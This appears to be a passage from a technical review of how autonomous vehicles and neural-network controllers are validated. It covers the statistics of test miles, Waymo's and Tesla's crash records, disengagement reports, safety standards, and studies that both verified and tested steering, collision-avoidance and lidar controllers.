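The zero-failure bound of 3/N works for miles as well as for simulated runs. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to road deaths for RAND, a US research organisation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A car with the same rate has a probability of (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death, which falls to 5% at

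n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet somewhat safer than human drivers would probably fail to complete the first 275 million miles without a death. The chance of at least one death over that distance is 95% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers and 91% for one that is 20% safer.

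The formula assumes that failures are independent, but deaths in the same crash are not. Driverless Future therefore counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets 291 million miles.

### Why showing an improvement takes longer

To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, a tester has to distinguish two similar rates. Let h be the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock give the mileage as

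n = λ [(1.645 + z) / (h − λ)]²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z sets the chance that a fleet with rate λ passes. With z = 0 the chance is 50%, and with z = 0.842 it is 80%.

For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, z = 0 gives about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet's count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √43, or 6.6, so the gap of 11 deaths is just large enough to be significant. Because the formula squares the gap, a fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing.

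| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to match the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar estimate for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km, where demonstrating a reduction at 5% significance would take 6.62 billion test kilometres (about 4.1 billion miles). Human drivers would have ten fatal accidents over that distance on average. An automated car that was no safer would have four or fewer only 3% of the time, so a count of four would be convincing evidence of a reduction. However, a car with half the human rate would have only a 44% chance of four or fewer.

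*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, for larger improvements. It objects that such models use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, for example, the formula above gives 177 million miles for an 80% chance of passing. Even a perfect record over that distance would not meet the zero-failure bound, and an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

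### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes in the same areas, regardless of fault. The crash counts below follow from its published figures. The intervals are exact Poisson limits that treat the human rate as known.

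| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The record also gives evidence about the kind of failure in the lane-keeping example. Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 54. The zero-failure bound puts its rate of such crashes below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

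Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would have had three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but those miles had to be free of deaths, and there has been one. The Arizona Daily Star describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car. With one death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* also notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

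The RAND benchmark is a poor match for a single fleet. It counts each death once, over the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's own rate includes every death in any crash involving one of its vehicles. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, which give 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A like-for-like benchmark would be above 1.09 and require fewer miles. National figures also include rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison does not cover.

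### How much depends on the human benchmark

Waymo's rate of injury crashes differs little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), mainly because the human rates differ.

Waymo adjusts that benchmark in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also assumes that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

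The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports on automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They judged 22% of the 736 incidents to be reportable or possibly reportable. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between 60% and 76%, but this interval does not account for errors in judging the reports.

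ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction. The two figures can both be right, because the IIHS study covers earlier years, includes crashes without injuries, and compares Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area without giving extra weight to dense districts.

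Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, for which the average fleet is the right comparison. That comparison does not show whether its software drives better than an attentive person in an equally modern car. Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important.

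### Tesla's smaller total

Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. All its robotaxis in California have a safety driver, while some in Texas have nobody supervising in the car. Understanding Robots points out that there are no good crash data yet for the driverless cars, and that performance with a safety driver may not predict performance without one.

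Even if all 10 million miles were driverless, they could be enough to compare only the more common outcomes. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about 32 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a large difference. They would have only 1.7 crashes with a serious injury, so a record of zero would prove little. Waymo's figures for Atlanta, for example, show a 100% reduction in serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

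### What road miles catch

Real traffic includes events that nobody modelled. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The bicycle equations don't include pedestrians, and a simulator would have included this case only if someone had thought of it. Driving on real roads can also expose a problem before it causes an injury. In May 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents of that kind in Phoenix.

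With enough miles, ordinary driving also reveals very narrow defects. If the lane-keeping car's offset has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the spike produces a command above 0.2 rad about once in 4.5 million miles. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives almost exactly this distance as the combined total for all companies testing in the state in one year, so together they would have encountered the spike about once. A fleet with Waymo's mileage would have encountered it about 60 times, but by then the cars would already be carrying passengers. A spike a thousand times narrower would appear about once in 4.5 billion miles.

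### Where the mileage stops helping

A large total can include very little driving in a particular condition. If a condition occurs on 0.1% of Waymo's miles, the fleet has driven only 271,000 miles in it. Human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance at their average rate. The record includes hardly any driving in snow, because the five areas get almost none. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that finding every unusual case on the road is impossible and that the company relies on closed-loop simulation for the rarest ones.

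Road-test results also depend on which roads the cars drive. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A record from those roads gives little direct evidence of how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road, or even in a new city with different junctions and weather.

Miles driven on older software are weaker evidence about a new release, because the changed network may fail where the previous one did not. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so a release used for one month would collect about 17 million. That is enough to detect a large change in injury crashes, but human drivers would have fewer than four serious ones over that distance. Pooling miles across releases narrows the confidence intervals, but it assumes that the releases are about equally safe.

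*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, points out, however, that testers need not start from complete ignorance. No developer would put a car on the road without precautions that give some confidence beforehand, so the useful question is how much confidence the miles add. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% confident that a car has a tenth of the human death rate and gives a 10% chance to its having twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the confidence rises to 98.6%, though this result is too optimistic if the starting figures are. A proof could justify part of the initial confidence, but only about failures that its model includes.

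### Disengagement counts

Companies testing with a safety driver have few crashes to analyse, so the public often compares disengagements instead. California defines these as occasions when the system detects a failure or when safe operation requires the driver to take over. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* cites critics who say this wording lets companies leave out some failures.

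The counts also depend on where a company tests and how cautious its drivers are, so a company can improve its figure without making its software safer by choosing easy roads or telling drivers to intervene later. Small totals also make the rates imprecise. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* ranks BMW second for that year based on one disengagement in 638 miles, but a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in about 115 miles and one in 25,000. Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles gave a far more precise rate, but the rate of interventions need not follow the rate of crashes.

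A safety driver could do little about the spike, because the lane-keeping car crosses the line about a quarter of a second after the bad command, before most people could react.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, suits components whose failure modes engineers can list. Ghalan and colleagues note that theorem provers still have a role in certifying conventional, deterministic software under it. The spike fits this standard badly, because no part breaks and the computer runs the network exactly as trained. It is closer to the hazards covered by ISO 21448, which exist without any malfunction. Under that standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, including unanticipated ones, and justify the remaining risk.

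ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety requirements to AI components in vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Waymo bases its decision to release software on a safety case and uses the crash record to check it afterwards. Since these standards do not prescribe a mileage, a proof cannot reduce test miles by a fixed amount. A developer can include a proof in the safety case as evidence, but must then defend the declared input set and the vehicle model. Ghalan and colleagues propose their bounds as evidence of this kind, and say that automotive validation has barely begun to use the method.

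In the United States, the main federal source of crash data is an order that has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, but its thresholds are now closer to those for police reports. Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish it. State rules differ on whether a car needs a safety driver. Under the federal order, a company that has formally verified its controller must report the same crashes as one that has not.

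## Controllers that were both verified and tested

Three studies both verified learned controllers and ran them, so verification and test results can be compared on the same or closely related networks. Ghalan and colleagues studied a simulated car that steers from camera images. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied simulated aircraft. Ivanov and colleagues drove a small real car through indoor hallways. None of these networks controlled a full-size vehicle on a public road.

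### Camera steering in fog, darkness and low sun

In CARLA, Ghalan and colleagues trained two small steering networks for a highway loop and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. In each pair, the clear-trained network learned to drive only in clear conditions, while the mixed-trained network also learned to drive in fog, at night and in low sun, when the terrain shades the whole road. Small networks are quicker to verify but harder to train well, so for each road the researchers first trained a larger network, then trained the two small ones to imitate it. They ran verification only on the small networks.

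The limit on steering error comes from the linearised car model. A constant error Δδ turns the car at a rate of (v/L)Δδ. Integrating once for the heading and again for the sideways movement gives the drift v²T²Δδ/(2L) used earlier. With 0.668 m of room and T = 1.85 s, the limit is 0.0147 rad. The networks' steering values are fractions of a maximum angle of 70 degrees (1.222 rad), so the limit in those units is 0.0120.

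To describe a disturbance, Ghalan and colleagues rendered two pictures from each camera position p, one in clear conditions and one in the disturbed condition, and blended them:

xₚ(s) = xₚ(clear) + s [xₚ(disturbed) − xₚ(clear)], with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

The strength s is the only unknown at each position. CROWN bounds Δₚ(s), the difference between the network's command on the blended picture and its command on the clear one. The network earns a certificate for the condition if

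|(1/P) Σ Δₚ(sₚ)| ≤ 0.0120

for every choice of strengths s₁ to s_P at the P positions along the lap. The arterial has 133 positions. Trying only ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ laps, whereas the bound takes a few minutes.

The test averages steering error over the lap because an error that soon reverses has little effect on the car's path. When the tolerance was applied to the worst single picture instead, the test rejected networks that drove cleanly.

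Each network also drove three laps in each condition, with the disturbance at full strength. The table gives the largest offset for the networks that stayed in their lane.

| Network and condition | Highway, driving | Highway, verification | Arterial, driving | Arterial, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | passed, 0.40 m | certified | left lane | not certified |
| Clear-trained, night | left lane | not certified | left lane | not certified |
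| Clear-trained, low sun | left lane | not certified | left lane | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, fog | passed, 0.11 m | certified | passed, 0.59 m | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, night | passed, 0.26 m | certified | passed, 0.30 m | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, low sun | passed, 0.16 m | certified | passed, 0.67 m | certified |

The driving and verification results agree in 10 of these 12 cases. The table omits the four cases in clear conditions, where the test compares each picture with itself, so the certificate is automatic.

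### Which results could have gone either way

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues verified a mixed-trained network only after it had driven in all four conditions without leaving its lane. Six of the 12 driving results were therefore fixed in advance. Verification matched the driving results in all six clear-trained cases, but T was derived from the highway laps, so the three highway cases are not an independent test. However, the highway verdicts stay the same for any T within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

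This leaves three independent predictions, all for the clear-trained network on the arterial, and the car left its lane in all three cases. A much simpler rule, that a network can drive only in the conditions it was trained on, also predicts those failures. It matches the driving results in 11 of the 12 cases, all except the clear-trained network in fog on the highway.

For the mixed-trained network on the arterial, no single strength of fog or darkness takes the average error outside the tolerance. If the strength may differ from one position to the next, the error can reach 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths that produce these errors, so the two disagreements do not come from loose bounds. Real fog does vary along a road, but to produce such an error it would have to thicken and thin in a pattern that always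 pushed the car the same way.

Other evidence suggests that fog on the arterial is a marginal case. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-trained networks and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter pass mark. None passed, and fog eliminated every network that reached the fog test. Refusing to certify this condition may therefore be useful, even though the original network completed its laps.

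### Failures inside the steering tolerance

On the arterial, the clear-trained network left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At the full strength used for those laps, its average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both conditions. The same type of network also failed in low sun on the highway, where its error did not exceed the tolerance at any single strength. In at least three of the five failing cases, therefore, the criterion does not explain the failure at the strength that was driven.

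Ghalan and colleagues attribute the two arterial failures to intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. The average error peaks at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60). But nobody drove the car at those strengths, and an error at 41% strength cannot explain why a car left its lane at 100%. The fog result also depends on the fitted horizon, since reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 s would bring the peak error in fog within the tolerance.

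A blend at s = 0.41 may not look like thinner fog, either. If the full fog lets through 10% of the light from a distant lane marking, fog of half the density lets through 32%, but an even blend of the clear and foggy pictures keeps 55%. Ghalan and colleagues had already rejected a mathematical model of fog because the networks reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's fog, although the pictures matched fairly well. The same could be true of the blends. Driving a case in simulation takes about as long as computing its bound, so laps in thinner rendered fog would be a quick check. Ghalan and colleagues plan to drive the predicted failures in later work.

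Averaging may also explain the failed laps, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A network that steered 0.05 rad too far left for half the lap and 0.05 rad too far right for the other half would have an average error of zero, yet either error, if uncorrected, would take the car out of its lane in about one second. A large but brief error can also stay within the tolerance of 0.0147 rad, since a steering error of the full 70 degrees at one of the 133 positions adds only 0.0092 rad to the average.

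The tolerance also ignores feedback, which can make it too strict or too lenient. With the spike removed from the example's controller, adding a constant 0.0147 rad to every command makes the car drift out to 11 cm and settle 9.8 cm from the centre. The error would have to be about six times as large to push the car out of the lane. The tolerance is too lenient if fog stops a network from responding to the car's position. On a straight road, a network that always steered straight ahead in fog would match its clear-weather command whenever the car was centred, so it could be certified and still let the car drift over the line.

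The certificate covers every blend strength but only a sample of camera positions, one every eighth control step, or about 14 m apart. It would therefore be a poor way to look for the 4 mm spike. It also does not guarantee a margin, since the mixed-trained network was certified for low sun on the arterial, where the car used all 2.19 ft (0.668 m) of its room. These results support using bounds to choose further tests, but they do not establish that a certified network will keep the car in its lane.

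### From a table of advice to 45 networks

Bak and Tran studied ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. The system's motion fits a linear model exactly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider ACAS X family as an accepted international standard whose logic comes from dynamic programming, an optimisation method that accounts for the later consequences of each action. In an early ACAS Xu prototype, this method produced a large table of scores, which the designers compressed into neural networks about a thousandth of the size.

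Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen tested one large network of this kind in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). They simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0127% with the network and 0.0155% with the original table, so the network looked slightly safer. But it took 50 times as long as the table to produce its advice. They therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The collision figures do not apply to these small networks.

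The Reluplex proofs for 45 such networks concern single commands. Bak and Tran instead checked whether the advice prevents collisions over a whole encounter. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart horizontally.

Their assumptions make the networks' task easier. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each turn command exactly and immediately. A collision under these conditions cannot be blamed on noise or a slow response, but a proof is less valuable because it does not cover an intruder that turns or a sensor that is slightly wrong.

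### Searching backwards through rounded states

The networks can issue only five commands, which are to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. While the aircraft turns at a constant rate c, the two components of its velocity satisfy

dvₓ/dt = −c v_y and dv_y/dt = c vₓ

These equations are linear, so a single matrix gives the exact motion over the one second between commands. The lane-keeping car's equations were also linear at a fixed turn rate, but its controller could command a continuous range of rates. This controller has only five possible rates, so the verifier can treat each one separately and does not need to bound a remainder.

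Bak and Tran also round the state to a grid before it enters the network. Every state in a grid cell then receives the same command, so one run of the network settles the whole cell. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide all near-collision states into cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier states, and discard any cell whose command differs from the one assumed in step 2.
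4. Repeat from the remaining cells until none are left, or until one is more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) away, where an encounter begins.

If every branch runs out of cells, the rounded system is safe. If a branch reaches the starting distance, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter from one of that branch's starting states, using the original networks without rounding. If the simulation produces no collision, they halve the grid spacing for one of the quantities and search again.

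The method only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or type. But the proof holds only if the aircraft rounds its inputs the same way. As with the 8-bit offset and the spike, rounding can skip over a narrow defect that the original network still has. Bak and Tran suggest that a network with the rounding step built in could be attractive for certification.

### The collisions and what random simulation missed

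The first search covered the entire operating range, with speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. It began with 1.27 million cells and usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions also occurred with the original networks.

In one case the aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear, and the two pass within about 310 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though it would probably require retraining the networks.

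Another case is more worrying because the networks cause the collision. An aircraft flying at 114 ft/s has already moved clear of the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s. Based on the published starting state, the two would pass about 4,250 ft apart if both flew straight. The networks instead command a series of right turns that take the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 ft. The networks could still appear beneficial in a count of collisions over many simulated encounters if they prevented more collisions than they caused.

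In a third case, the command changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, and the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the intruder's direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Since most failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, the researchers restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The search then proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, the original networks have a collision in which the two aircraft end up 498.5 ft apart, just under the 500 ft collision threshold.

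Besides the rounding, the proof at high speed has another gap, because the search checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Because the search covers all starting distances, it would often catch such a pass from a slightly different start, but the proof does not guarantee this. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks would close the gap.

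They also tested the original networks by random simulation under the same ideal assumptions, drawing starting states evenly from the operating range. They ran 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and 150 million with them at different altitudes.

| | Same altitude | Different altitudes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Average runs per collision | 88,000 | 21 million |
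| Fastest aircraft in a collision, random simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest aircraft in a collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The earlier tests covered 1.5 million encounters. If the aircraft start at different altitudes, a batch of that many runs has about a 93% chance of containing no collision. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

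These rates do not predict how often real aircraft would collide, because not all combinations of speeds are equally common in real traffic. Few encounters involve one aircraft at 114 ft/s (68 knots) and another at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots). The collisions also involved an early prototype's networks and do not show a fault in the ACAS X standard.

The quantised search is also fast. Other researchers had needed 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler collision-avoidance system safe at one fixed pair of speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours.

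### A racing car steered by lidar

Of the three groups, only Ivanov and colleagues tested on a real vehicle. Their networks steered a small racing car along hallways with right-angle turns, at up to about 2.4 m/s. The only input was distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by reflecting laser beams off objects. The group trained 12 networks on 21 lidar beams, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3.

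Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run with one turn, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway. Their tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as additional equations of motion, and the reachability tool Flow* then encloses the motion of the whole closed loop with Taylor models. They did not linearise the car, but they simplified the kinematic bicycle model by setting the slip angle to zero, and saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

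The lidar was harder to model than the car's motion. Each beam's distance depends on which wall it hits, and near a corner a small difference in position can move a beam from one wall to another. The verifier has to check every possible combination of beams and walls, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of beams. The car's real lidar has 1,081 beams. With 41 beams, Verisig completed the proof for one network on all but 2 of the 100 pieces of the starting range in 24 hours, and with 61 beams it proved nothing.

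For the 21-beam networks, Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and tried narrower ones if the bounds were too loose. Each piece took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average. They obtained proofs for ten of the 12 networks. The study's 2019 preprint had reported proofs for only seven, so a missing proof may reflect the state of the tool more than a fault in the network.

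### What happened in the real hallway

The hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. A laser beam that hits such a surface may not return to the lidar, which then registers open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. The table groups the published results by how easily each network was verified.

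| Verification result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to lidar faults that the covers did not prevent. That explanation is consistent with the proofs, whose lidar model has no faults. Measurements with the car standing still also supported the model, since more than 90% of the beams that were not reflected away gave distances within 5 cm of those predicted.

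The results do not show that networks with a proof are safer than those without one. With the surfaces covered, the two networks without a proof did just as well, with 19 safe runs out of 20. Ten runs per network are also too few to detect small differences, since even ten safe runs out of ten would only show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 26%.

With the surfaces exposed, the ten verified networks completed only 64 of 100 runs, and one crashed every time. Those whose proofs needed narrower pieces did worse than the rest, which fits Ivanov and colleagues' suggestion that such networks are more sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The training algorithm made a larger difference. Networks trained with TD3 completed 50 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG completed only 22 of 60. One DDPG network verified with the wider pieces completed just two of its ten runs.

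After the fault appeared in the real runs, Ivanov and colleagues reproduced it in simulation by removing five random beams near the turn and rerunning four of the networks.

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing beams | Safe on the real course, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, controller 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, controller 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
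| TD3, 64 units per layer, controller 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer, controller 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

All four networks were verified under the model without faults. The simulation separated the weaker networks from the stronger ones, although its safe rates did not exactly match the real ones. Ivanov and colleagues knew that missing beams were the fault but could not train a network that coped with them, so they had no robust controller to verify.

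### Later proofs without a time limit

The proofs for the racing car cover only seven seconds, and each further step would add over-approximation. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer check whether the network's commands always stay inside a control envelope already proved safe for unlimited time, so they don't need to follow trajectories. Prebet and colleagues later did the same for their highway networks.

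Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but envelopes usually contain products of variables. For example, a car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed. The method encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear ones, runs an ordinary network verifier, and uses exact arithmetic to check any counterexample that the approximation may have caused. This is again a linear approximation with a check on its error, but it is applied to the safety condition instead of the plant.

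They tested the method on networks for vertical collision avoidance, which tell an aircraft to climb or descend. In some scenarios, the method proved the networks safe for unlimited time. For the unsafe scenarios, it listed every region of states in which the network's advice falls outside the envelope. A complete list is more useful for repairs than a single counterexample, because a developer can retrain the network on all of those regions or switch to a fallback controller there.

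### Results by method

The table compares the methods in the three main studies. "Missed" includes failures that a method could not have found because its model or test conditions excluded them.

| Controller and method | Found | Missed | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera steering, bounds | Withheld certificates in all five cases where the car left its lane | The cause of at least three of those failures at full strength | Whether the predicted errors at intermediate strengths would make the car leave its lane |
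| Camera steering, simulated laps | Five failing cases at full strength | Any failure at strengths that nobody drove | Whether the networks are safe between the tested strengths |
| Collision avoidance, backward search | Collisions at speeds where random simulation found none | Failures that need sensor noise, delay or a turning intruder | Whether the original networks are safe above 1,000 ft/s |
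| Collision avoidance, random simulation | About 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs at the same altitude | Collisions involving fast aircraft or slow intruders | Whether any range of speeds is safe |
| Racing car, reachability | Proofs for ten of 12 networks with 21 beams | Crashes caused by missing lidar beams | Two networks with 21 beams and both with 61 |
| Racing car, real runs | Crashes caused by reflective surfaces | Any failure too rare to appear in ten runs per setting | Which of the better networks is safest |
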